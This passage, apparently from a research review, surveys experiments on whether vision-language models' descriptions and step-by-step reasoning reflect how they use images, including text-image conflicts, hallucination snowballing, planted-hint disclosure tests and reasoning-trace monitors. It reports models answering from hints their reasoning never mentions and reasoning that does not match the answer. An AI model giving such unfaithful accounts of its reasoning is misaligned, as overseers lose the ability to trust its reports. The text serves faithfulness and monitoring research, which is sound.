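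So two responses can open with exactly the same words and still depend on the image to different degrees after that. In the replay, however, the baselines differed between the conditions, and the model recomputed the vectors at the 64 tokens as well as those at the question, so the effect can't be attributed to the question's vectors alone.

A count of responses shows the hidden content more concretely. The researchers sorted 100 responses from each condition by whether the text had stated the colours needed for the answer by the 64-token mark. With the image available during the question, 42 responses had stated the colours and went on to the right answer, and the same number did under the knockout. Another 27 had stated none of the needed colours but still reached the right answer, compared with 23 under the knockout.

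Those 23 answers were right even though the text had not given the colours by token 64 and the response had no access to the image afterwards. Some were probably guesses, since the correct count was always 0, 1 or 2. The rest must have relied on image content that the model had already stored at the words of the question or of its own response. In the other condition, where the question had no access to the image, the corresponding number fell from 62 to 29. This comparison is weaker than the replay because the two groups contain different responses, but it supports the same conclusion.

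The wrong answers followed a pattern too. In one set of images, every response answered "0" when the question had no access to the image and the knockout began within the first 32 tokens. In another set, with the knockout starting at token 64, 43 of the 67 wrong responses stated that the quarter contained only the red triangle from the first turn, which was the only object in that quarter that the conversation had mentioned.

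Chen and colleagues saw similar errors when they deleted parts of the stored image vectors. Late in a conversation, the model typically wrote, wrongly, that an object was absent. A reader would take such a statement for an observation, because nothing in the wording shows that the model could no longer access the image, or the relevant part of it, when it wrote the sentence.

### Before and after the colours are on the page

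Fixed cut-offs such as 64 tokens catch different responses at different stages. Osaka and colleagues therefore also timed the block by content. They placed it either just where the response was about to give the first needed colour, or just after the text had given enough to work out the count. This is the knockout loss in percentage points:

| Image access during the question | Before the first needed colour | After enough colours |
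|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Blocked | 29.0 | 1.4 |

Each figure is based on 72 to 96 responses. The difference between before and after also appeared in the 66 images for which all four measurements were possible.

A knockout removes information, and a model may compensate for the loss in ways it normally wouldn't. The researchers therefore also tested replacing the image. They recoloured some of the shapes so that the correct count changed, for example from 1 to 2, then ran the model on the new picture and stored the vectors. They inserted those vectors at the image positions of the original run, at every layer, while keeping everything computed at the text positions.

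The swap made the model more likely to give the answer that fitted the new image, but only before the response had stated the needed colours. After that, the model no longer followed the image tokens, even though it could still read all of them and they supported a different answer.

Two controls make it unlikely that just any replacement would have the same effect. Inserting vectors computed from the same image reproduced the original output exactly in all 59 checks. Changing a colour in an irrelevant quarter of the picture lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points when attention from the question to the image was allowed, a drop compatible with no effect. When that attention was blocked, accuracy did not fall.

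This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that written text takes over from the image. But the earlier and later points in a response differ in more than whether the colours have been written down. By the later point, the model has written more text overall, and its answer may already be fixed. The vectors at the written words also still carry whatever the model computed from the original image, which could include the count itself. Showing that the words are responsible would require changing them, which the swap doesn't do.

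The timing also depends on a labelling rule that compares the text with the true colours of the shapes. No independent annotator checked the rule. An overseer could not use it on a new photograph, because it requires the true attributes, which the overseer is trying to find out.

### Differences in the second model

InternVL3-14B showed the same contrast between direct and step-by-step answers, and supplying the colours reduced the loss in the single-turn counting task. But in the two-turn task, the complete, partial and unrelated descriptions gave similar results.

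Cutting the question off from the image also had a shorter-lived effect than in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. As in Qwen, it increased the loss from a block at the start of the response, but the difference became small when the block began later, whereas in Qwen it persisted. The models differ in size, training and construction, so we can't tell which of these matters. An overseer therefore has to measure the point at which a response stops depending on the image separately for each model.

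### Why a knockout loss of zero doesn't show that the image went unused

The knockout blocks attention from the response tokens to the image tokens, but the response tokens can still access image content stored at the question tokens. Both routes are part of the direct path.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measured which of the two routes a model normally takes. They paired images that had different correct answers to the same question. While the model processed one image, they replaced the vectors at the question's words with those from the run on the other. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question's vectors supported the other. This is how often Qwen3-VL-4B followed the question's vectors:

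| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Saying where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Saying where an object is in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

The model named objects by drawing on the image tokens directly when answering. To identify relations between objects, it used image information already stored at the question's token positions. Which of these two routes it used to locate an object in the image depended on the kind of picture. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming partly to the route through the question.

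Salazar and colleagues then blocked the model's normal route, which was to read the image tokens directly. The model could switch to the question's vectors and keep its accuracy. A knockout loss of zero can therefore occur even when the model normally reads the image at that point. They conclude that blocking shows what a model could do, which may differ from what it normally does. Their tests used one-word answers, so they don't establish how often models switch in this way during a long chain of reasoning.

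Sometimes a model loses nothing when it can't use the image, because it didn't need it. Chen and colleagues removed all the image vectors after the first turn in 2,064 conversations about photographs. In 25.3% of them, the model then predicted the later reference answers better. When the results are averaged, these gains partly cancel the losses on questions that do need the image.

A positive loss is easier to interpret than a zero loss because it shows that, in that setup, the model didn't make up for the missing access by using other sources. The image-vector swap is also more informative than a zero loss, because it leaves the route open and changes the information the model gets through it.

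### What someone reading the text can conclude

Suppose a model writes that a quarter of the picture contains a blue square, a red triangle and a red square, and then answers that there is one blue object. The experiments suggest that, after writing the first sentence, a model like Qwen2.5-VL-32B no longer needs the image to count the blue objects. The text is then a plausible record of what the answer is based on, so it is worth checking against the picture. The finding also gives some support to the description rewards in Vision-SR1 and Visionary-R1, which favour text containing the facts that the answer requires. Still, the fact that a model no longer needs the image doesn't prove that it used the text.

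If the model writes only that it has examined the lower right quarter and then gives the correct count, an overseer can tell that the text doesn't contain enough information to reach that count.

But a reader can't tell from the text what the question's vectors already contained. In the replay experiment, the model depended on the image to different degrees even when the openings were identical.

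### Removing image tokens from the later layers

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) intervened more broadly by deleting the image tokens after a chosen layer, so that neither the question tokens nor the response tokens could attend to them in later layers.

Blocking the image tokens early did fairly little harm to single-token answers but made captions much worse. The researchers also had two 7-billion-parameter models write a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning before the answer. Quality fell most for the caption and least for the summary. When the image tokens were blocked very early, the models did better answering immediately than writing the reasoning first.

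The written explanation could get worse without the final answer becoming wrong. Ghosh and colleagues read this as a partial separation between the two, which would worry anyone who relies on the explanation. The measurements exaggerate the separation somewhat, because the text was scored by its similarity to what the intact model had written, and a caption can be heavily reworded and still be accurate. A multiple-choice answer either matches or doesn't, and it sometimes matches by luck.

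### Fluent reasoning with almost no measured influence

Text-only models offer a simpler case, because there is no image to compete with the written reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran models with and without a chain of reasoning. They then replaced the vectors at the reasoning's words with vectors from the run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen positions elsewhere. At layer $\ell$, with $\Delta_{\text{CoT}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ for the two drops, their mediation index is

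$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{CoT}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

with a rule that sets the index to zero when both drops are tiny. A value near 1 means that the effect is specific to the reasoning's words. Averaged over layers, the index was 0.0820 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained for reasoning, and 0.0065 for the nearly four times larger phi-4. For Qwen3-4B it was 0.0000, although the model wrote plausible reasoning. On grade-school mathematics problems, the index tended to be higher when a problem required several steps of calculation.

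As with the knockout loss, a zero here is hard to interpret. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that the model may have read the reasoning in earlier layers and moved the content to other positions, where a later replacement would miss it. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-4B, whose average was zero at every layer.

A model could also score zero while depending on its reasoning, because the index is zero whenever the random positions matter at least as much as the reasoning, and those positions can include the words of the question. The evidence is thin, since the detailed layer-by-layer plots cover only 20 questions. Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical values in every column of the results table, which looks like a copying error.

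## When the text and the image disagree

Osaka and colleagues found that a correct list of colours can replace the image, but they didn't test a list with a wrong colour in it. Researchers who study such conflicts pair an image with text that contradicts it and check which one the model's answer matches.

Contradictory text can reach a model in three ways:

- A user or a document supplies it, for example as a caption, a web page or a doctor's note. The model has some reason to take it into account, because the author may know things that the picture doesn't show.
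- The model wrote it earlier, for example when it described the image. This is the case that matters for visible intermediates.
- An experimenter takes text from another model and places it in the conversation as if the tested model had written it. Every model then faces the same errors, but in wording it might never have produced.

Most experiments supply the text to the model, so their results may not apply to descriptions the model writes itself. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a different conflict, between the image and what a model learned in training, using pictures such as a wolf howling at the sun.

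### Counting which source the answer follows

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLMs with a design that later work has built on. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one passage supporting the correct answer and one supporting a wrong answer. A third passage came from an unrelated Wikipedia article. The models answered from the image alone, from the passage alone and from both together, with a warning that the text might contain errors.

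Deng and colleagues kept the items where the image-only and text-only answers differed. They then sorted the combined answers by whether they matched the image-only answer, the text-only answer or neither. If $p_{\text{txt}}$ and $p_{\text{img}}$ are the shares that matched the text and the image, the text preference ratio is

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

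These are some of the results for ordinary questions about photographs. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with a false passage | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
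| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Deng and colleagues called the pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase describes the models at the bottom of the table much better than those at the top. The ratio can also understate the harm from false text, because it leaves out answers that match neither source. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B have nearly the same ratio, but false text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 8 points and Qwen2-VL-7B's by about 35.

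In a test closer to real use, the models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code, which a phishing site can fill with misleading brand names. Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4% when the code was misleading, but GPT-4o didn't get worse.

Telling a model to focus on the image made little difference. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples helped much more, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false passages from 28.7% to 71.3%, though its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 87.6%.

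Deng and colleagues also found that models tended to follow the text when they were confident about the text and unsure about the image, and to follow the image when the reverse was true. A model that behaves like this is still using the image. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) extended this work with sets of conflicting items in which the image and the text each became harder to interpret step by step.

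### Models that favour the image

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave four 7-billion-parameter models pictures with mismatched captions, such as a dog captioned as a cat. They asked the models either what was in the image or what the caption said, so each question had one right answer.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did far worse when asked about the caption than when asked about the image, and often answered from the image instead. Qwen2.5-VL had the opposite problem on two datasets of very small pictures, where it answered from the caption when asked about the image. It was fairly balanced on the other datasets.

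Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could recover the content of the image, the content of the caption and whether the two matched, so the models had kept information from both sources. The vectors differed in how prominently they represented each source. Hua and colleagues grouped the vectors into clusters and checked whether the clusters followed the image labels or the caption labels. The more closely the clusters followed the source named in the question, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94.

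They also found individual attention heads (the units that compute attention within a layer) that affected whether the model followed the image or the caption. Amplifying some of these heads shifted answers towards the image or towards the caption regardless of the question, while amplifying others shifted answers towards whichever source the question named.

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) also examined models' internal layers when the text and image conflicted. In many failures, the correct visual answer had the higher probability in the middle layers, but the text's answer overtook it in later layers. In failed cases, 85% of the shifts between sources were towards the text. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise what was in the picture.

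### Adding up the evidence

A model may follow the text over the image because it gives text extra weight or because the text is clearer. Counting how often it follows the text can't distinguish these explanations. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated them with a method used to study how people combine sight and touch according to how reliable each is.

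They measured a model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer. Zero means no preference, and a positive number favours the text's answer. Each item needs four measurements: with the question alone ($\pi_0$), with the text ($s_T$), with the image ($s_V$) and with both ($s_J$). The evidence from a source is how far it moves the preference on its own:

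$$e_T = s_T - \pi_0, \qquad e_V = s_V - \pi_0$$

The rule predicts the preference with both sources present:

$$\hat{s}_J = \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V + \pi_0$$

The two fitted parameters, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, are the weights a model gives to textual and visual evidence. They stay the same for all items in a dataset, while the evidence changes from item to item. If both weights are 1, the rule is Bayes' rule for two sources that are independent once the answer is known.

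Suppose a picture shows a green traffic light, a passage says the light is red, and the model gives text a weight of 0.6 and vision a weight of 1. The second column shows the effect of garbling the passage, which makes it weaker evidence.

| | Clear passage | Garbled passage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting preference, $\pi_0$ | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Text evidence × 0.6 | 5 × 0.6 = +3.0 | 2 × 0.6 = +1.2 |
| Image evidence × 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
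| Total log-odds | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Probability of "red" | 82% | 43% |

Although the model weights vision more heavily than text, it follows the text when given the clear passage and the image when given the garbled one. The weights on text and vision are the same in both cases.

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on four open models and 2,765 conflicting items, blurring the images and replacing words in the passages to varying degrees. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted cases where both were. The rule explained 80–86% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3. A rival rule, that the model follows whichever source it is more confident about, did much worse. Allowing the two kinds of evidence to interact barely improved the original rule.

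The researchers also tried a different kind of damage, blacking out pixels instead of blurring the image and making passages vaguer instead of scrambling them. Weights fitted to the first kind of damage predicted the results of the second almost as well as weights fitted to the second kind.

With undamaged inputs, the textual evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence, depending on the model and dataset, partly because the passages state an answer outright, while the model has to work one out from the image. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight it gave vision. It still favoured the text on a set of real-world scenes, where the textual evidence was nearly three times as strong, but favoured the image on scanned documents, where the text's advantage was smaller. Much of the apparent bias towards text may therefore be a response to how clear the text is.

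The measurements compare the probabilities of two prepared answers instead of letting a model write freely. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, their choices matched the measured preference in 75–82% of the cases where they chose consistently.

### Following the text or preferring a concept

A model that answers "red" when the passage says "red" may be following the passage, or it may already favor that answer. Barua and colleagues accounted for this by measuring the model's starting preference. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, used a similar additive rule and added a more direct control. They paired each item that had an image of A and a document claiming B with an item in which A and B were swapped. A model that follows the text changes its answer from B to A, while one that prefers A answers A both times.

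| Model | Followed text in both | Followed image in both | Named the same thing in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 56% | 16% | 28% |

Basavaraj and Chandel attribute the last column to preferences for particular concepts and argue that a one-directional test would have counted all of these pairs as text-following. This overstates the problem, because a model that names A both times matches the text in only one of the two items. The model may also name A both times without preferring it, for instance because A is easy to see in its photograph and B is hard to see in the other. Choosing at random would put half the pairs in that column. Still, the control shows that a single answer matching the text is weak evidence that the model followed it.

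The fitted weights again differed between models. The two LLaVA models weighted text 1.23 and 1.32 times as heavily as the image, while Qwen2-VL weighted it 0.94 times as heavily and InternVL3 0.68 times. The three larger models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and Basavaraj and Chandel didn't check whether compression changed the results.

They also ran 500 items on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent closed model. It answered 96.8% of items correctly when the document was right and 60.2% when the document contradicted the image, so the problem hasn't disappeared with newer models. They couldn't measure Gemini's weights because the service doesn't reveal token probabilities.

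### When false text changes the description

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reports the most extreme recent result. It paired 499 pictures of strange scenes with false text, written by Gemini 3 Flash, that supported what one would normally expect to see. With this text, GPT-5.1 got 7.9% of questions right and gave answers that matched the text 92% of the time, despite an instruction to prioritize the image. The questions were already hard, since GPT-5.1 got only 26.3% right without any text.

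Lai and Huang then split the work into two calls. In the first, the model described the image to help answer the question, without seeing the false text. In the second, it answered using the description and the false text, without the image. Accuracy rose to 84.2%, but reached only 63.7% when the model could see the false text while describing the image. This suggests that the text had affected the description. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a description as an independent report on the image if the model could see misleading text while writing it.

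Separating the steps didn't help every model. Qwen3-VL's instruction-tuned version fell from 77.8% to 68.0%, and Kimi-K2.5 did slightly better when it could read the text while describing the image.

The source of the false text mattered even more. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new false text for 100 of the pictures, and GPT-5.1, given the image and text together, now scored 68.0%. How often a model follows one writer's false text may be a poor guide to how often it follows another's, or its own.

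### A false description in the model's own turn

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined a case closer to that of a model reading text it wrote itself. In hallucination snowballing, a model makes a false statement about an image and then wrongly answers a question it would otherwise have got right.

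In their main test, a two-turn conversation, the user asks for a description of an image, the assistant's turn gives a false one, and the user then asks a question that the description answers wrongly. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, so the errors weren't the tested models' own. The researchers also asked the models the same 4,973 questions without the conversation and compared the answers.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 15.0% and CogVLM's from 75.2% to 2.6%, while GPT-4V's fell only from 60.5% to 52.0%. The researchers also calculated a flip rate, the percentage of questions answered correctly by a model on its own that it then answered in line with the false description. The rate was 78% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 23% for GPT-4V.

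An unrelated first turn lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by only about 6 points, and a true description raised it to 89.3%, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain the larger drop.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a preliminary study of errors that models made themselves. They asked GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe images and, when a description contained a mistake, asked about it. On questions that the models could answer correctly without the description, more than 59% of the answers repeated the mistake. This is direct evidence that a model's own false description can affect its answer. However, models probably make these mistakes when the picture is hard for them, so we can't infer from this rate what would happen if someone changed a fact the model had seen clearly.

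These models are all several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The experiments also leave out the most informative test, which is to change one fact in a description the model has just written and let it continue. The experiments in the next section plant a hint in the prompt, so they change the model's input rather than its description.

### How far results on supplied text carry over

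Supplied text that contradicts an image can change a model's answer even when the model can see the image, and it has more influence when the image is harder to interpret. Both findings probably also apply to text the model writes itself. If so, a model relies on its own description most when the image is unclear, which is also when the description is most likely to be wrong.

The fitted weights are much harder to transfer to a model's own descriptions. The additive rule treats text and image as independent sources, which is reasonable when the text is by someone who knows the scene. But a model's own description comes from the same image, so in principle it adds no information about the scene, and an ideal observer who could see the image would give it no weight. Real models do benefit from writing things down, as the earlier experiments showed, because writing is part of how they work out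 the answer. That benefit doesn't come from independent evidence, so there's no reason to expect a model to give its own description the same weight as someone else's document.

The position of the text may also matter. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed text more when the text came before the image. A model's own description always comes after the image, which might reduce its influence, but it also comes right before the answer, which might increase it. Only a direct test would show which effect is larger.

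A model might also treat its own words differently if it can tell that it wrote them. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested the related ability to track whether information came from an image or from text. They gave 11 models mismatched images and captions and asked for the content of one or the other, and the best models were almost always right.

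They then removed or swapped the markers that label the two inputs in three of the better models. The models could still report the image's content well, but their reports of the caption fell to around chance. Image tokens differ from word tokens even without a label, whereas an unlabeled caption looks like any other text. Similarly, if only the markers of the assistant's turn distinguish a model's own description from a user's text, the model might mistake a false description placed in that turn for its own. They didn't test this, since they examined which kind of input the information came from, not who had written it.

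### Right answers and misleading text

If a model misdescribes the detail a question asks about, it can't give a correct answer that follows from its description. Suppose a photograph shows four mugs and the model, asked to count them, writes that there are three. If it then answers "three", the text is faithful but the answer is wrong. If it answers "four", the answer is right but the text misstates what the answer was based on.

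GPT-4V's low flip rate therefore makes it the better assistant, but an overseer can learn less from its answers about whether it used the description.

Attempts to fix snowballing face the same conflict. Zhong and colleagues adjusted the model's output towards what it would have said with only the image and the current question, which strengthened what this report calls the direct path. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy after a false description rose from 15.0% to 32.8%, and its flip rate fell from 78% to 54%. Fine-tuning a model to resist false documents might also make it rely less on its own descriptions, unless it learns to treat the two differently.

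Overriding the text can also reduce accuracy. Basavaraj and Chandel tested a rule that returned to the image-only answer whenever adding a document changed it. The rule helped when the documents were false, but it lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points when the documents were right and the images were heavily blurred.

An overseer gets some warning when a model overrides a description that contains the relevant fact. If the description lists three mugs and the answer is four, anyone can see the mismatch and check the photograph. The overseer gets no such warning when the model bypasses a true description.

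A model can also correct itself in writing. Zhong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V sometimes pointed out an error in the earlier description before answering. A correction such as "I wrote three mugs, but there are four" gives the user the right answer and shows the overseer which statement to disregard, though it doesn't prove how the model arrived at four.

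## Step-by-step reasoning about images: planted hints and unmentioned causes

Written reasoning is harder to test than a description. It mixes statements about the picture with calculations and general knowledge, and it often contains no single fact that an experimenter could replace with a false one and then look for in the answer. Many researchers change the model's input instead. In a planted-cue test, they add something that should not affect the answer, such as a note that the answer is B. When the model switches its answer to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note.

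The result doesn't settle whether the reasoning is faithful in the sense used so far. Suppose a planted note leads a model to write that a desk looks larger than a pillow and must therefore be closer, and the model answers "the desk" because of that sentence. The reasoning is faithful, since changing the sentence would change the answer, but it doesn't mention the note. A planted-cue test measures disclosure, which is whether the text mentions a cause the experimenter already knows about. An overseer needs disclosure too, because someone who reads only about the desk's size would look for the mistake in the size comparison instead of the note.

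### Cues in the text and cues in the image

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran such tests on 12 VLMs. They used 100 questions about which of two objects, each outlined by a coloured box, is closer to the camera. They planted matching cues in the text and in the image:

| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
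| Hint | A line suggesting an answer | The same hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the two options | The picture mirrored, so that the objects swap sides |

Each question had two versions, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with the cue favouring the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy shows how strongly the cue affects a model. For cues with a statistically significant effect, the researchers took the questions that a model got right in the first version and wrong in the second. They then used GPT-4.1 to classify whether the reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned it without relying on it, or never mentioned it.

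Ordinary models almost never mentioned the cue, however much it affected them, and neither did models trained to reason by imitating written examples. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini) mentioned it much more often and were less affected by it. But even these models mentioned image cues less than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the side an object was on. Image cues are more worrying for a VLM's overseer because they reach the model only through the image tokens.

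The reasoning-trained models mentioned cues more often when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, which is when an overseer most needs to know about it. Showing them solved examples in which the cue always marked the right option did not change how often they mentioned it. The comparison between models is a little rough because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning into its reply. A cue missing from either text might have appeared in the original reasoning.

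Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested cues that nobody had planted. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and some of the pictures show a bird against the wrong kind of background. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, wrong background | Reasoning relies openly on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
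| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97% | 49% | 41% |
| VLM-R1 | 93% | 29% | 83% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 75% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% |

Here the advantage of reinforcement learning disappears, and LLaVA-CoT, which learned from written examples, has the highest rate. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is more common among women, the same 12 models had to classify each person as blond or not. Gender was cited as a reason in between 0% and 1% of the reasoning, though many models mentioned it in passing.

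The researchers suggest that a model mentions a cue if relying on it would seem reasonable. A lake behind a bird is some evidence about the bird, whereas gender is a poor reason for calling someone's hair blond. This explanation also fits the planted cues, but the hair results support it only weakly. Models were at most 10 points less accurate on blond men and non-blond women than on the other photographs, and VLM-R1 was 4 points more accurate. The two groups also contain different photographs, so some of the gap may come from hair that is hard to classify. If gender didn't cause an error, there was no effect of gender for the reasoning to mention.

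Sometimes a model reasoned correctly toward one answer and then gave the other. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning and found more of it when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. It is a useful warning sign because it shows that the answer did not follow from the text, and a reader can notice it without knowing about the cue, but it was less common with image cues.

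### How early the answer settles

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tracked how the answers of 18 VLMs changed during reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each step, added the word "Answer:" and measured the probability of each option, with the image available throughout. For many models, the final answer was already the most probable option before the first step or within the first few, and later steps mostly raised its probability, whether it was right or wrong.

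With no limit on the number of steps, at least half of the correct answers from the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B were already settled before it wrote anything. The "Thinking" version, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, took a median of six steps when it was right and one when it was wrong.

This doesn't mean the reasoning rarely changes the answer. The researchers also counted how often answers given with and without reasoning differed. They used MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, whose versions range from one with the full problem in text to one with everything in the picture. The counts below are for 436 problems. Net gain is the share of wrong first answers that became right minus the share of right first answers that became wrong, calculated here from the counts.

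| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full text | 242 | 30 | 96 | 68 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary, picture only | 106 | 47 | 146 | 137 | 0.21 |
| Thinking, full text | 122 | 5 | 185 | 124 | 0.56 |
| Thinking, picture only | 92 | 16 | 162 | 166 | 0.35 |

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues report that ordinary models gain most from reasoning when the whole problem is in the picture, but the counts for this model show the opposite. They also take the larger gains of the Thinking models as a sign that training makes reasoning better at correcting mistakes. That may be so, but on the full-text problems this Thinking model's first answers were right only 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model trained to reason before it answers does badly when forced to answer immediately,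 so part of its gain comes from its artificially low initial accuracy.

Cutting the reasoning short gives better evidence that the text matters. On MathVerse, the Qwen3-VL Thinking models became steadily more accurate as they received more of their own reasoning, even though they always had the image. The accuracy of the ordinary versions changed little, as did that of most models of both kinds on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. An overseer therefore has more reason to assume that a Thinking model used the text to solve a geometry problem than that an ordinary model used it to answer an easy science question. But an answer that settles early could still depend on the text, since a false step might have changed it.

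### Reading the source of an answer from the trace

The same researchers then planted misleading text hints that contradicted the image. They used only problems that appeared entirely in the picture, so the hint was the only text that favoured a particular answer. For example, they told the model that a Stanford professor had indicated option B, or that it had bribed a staff member for the solution. They kept problems that a model usually got right without a hint and sampled ten answers with the hint and ten without. Most hints moved the models towards the suggested wrong answer, and the professor's opinion had more influence than the user's.

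A second model, the monitor, read each reasoning trace. In one condition, it was told about the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was not told about the hint and judged whether the answer was based on the image. The score combines the share of influenced answers the monitor flags with the share of uninfluenced answers it clears, so guessing gives 0.25 and perfect judgment gives 1.

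The monitor that wasn't told about the hint did better on ordinary models, while the one that was told did better on reasoning-trained models. In one trace, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, found that this wasn't among the options, and answered "D" (90°), the option given in the hint. The trace never mentioned the hint, so the informed monitor, whose instructions required an explicit mention, classified the hint as ignored. The uninformed monitor detected that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

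In the second, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3, option D. It then wrote that the professor had said C and answered "C". The informed monitor caught this, but the uninformed one judged the answer to be based on the image.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent reasoning can conceal reliance on text. This example doesn't really show concealment, because the model stated outright why it chose C. The monitor misread the final answer as D. Its instructions also told it to reject answers that abandon what the model had found in the image, so a careful reader could have judged this one correctly. But people also misread long texts, so the practical problem remains. The researchers also tried a newer monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, on one hint and two models, and it scored about the same.

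Writing the hint on the image instead of in the text usually made little difference to its influence or to how easily a monitor could detect it. The exception was a subtle hint, a line of program output that gave B as a "reward estimate". It had almost no effect as text but changed answers when placed in the image.

### Finding the differences between two pictures

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning. They made 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ only where an object has changed colour, moved or disappeared. A model can't work out these differences from the wording of the question, so it has to compare the pictures.

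Models were shown pairs of pictures with a single difference and asked whether the two were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, which had more objects and smaller changes. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the rate rose from 16.5% to 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% to 12.2%, but only because it called most of the hard pairs identical, so a low rate does not show that a model noticed the difference.

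For pairs with two to five differences, the researchers first asked a model to count the differences. They then repeated its number as a fact and asked it to describe them, so a model that had counted too many was in effect asked to invent some. The best model, GLM-4.5V, described real differences 58.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 39.3% of the time.

Lv and colleagues contrast GLM-4.5V's 58.3% with its 92.5% on a score for noticing that something had changed, and call the gap "seeing but lying". That label goes too far, because a model can notice that two pictures differ without being able to tell what changed, in which case its description is a guess. They also define the higher score in two ways, first as noticing any difference and elsewhere as getting close to the right number. Neither definition requires the model to find the right differences.

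They also used attention maps to distinguish two kinds of failure. In what they call perceptual blindness, the model pays little attention to the changed area and guesses. In perception-reasoning dissociation, it attends to the right area but describes it wrongly, for example by calling two plates of different food identical. The distinction is useful, but attention to an area doesn't prove that the model perceived its contents, so the second group probably includes some failures of perception.

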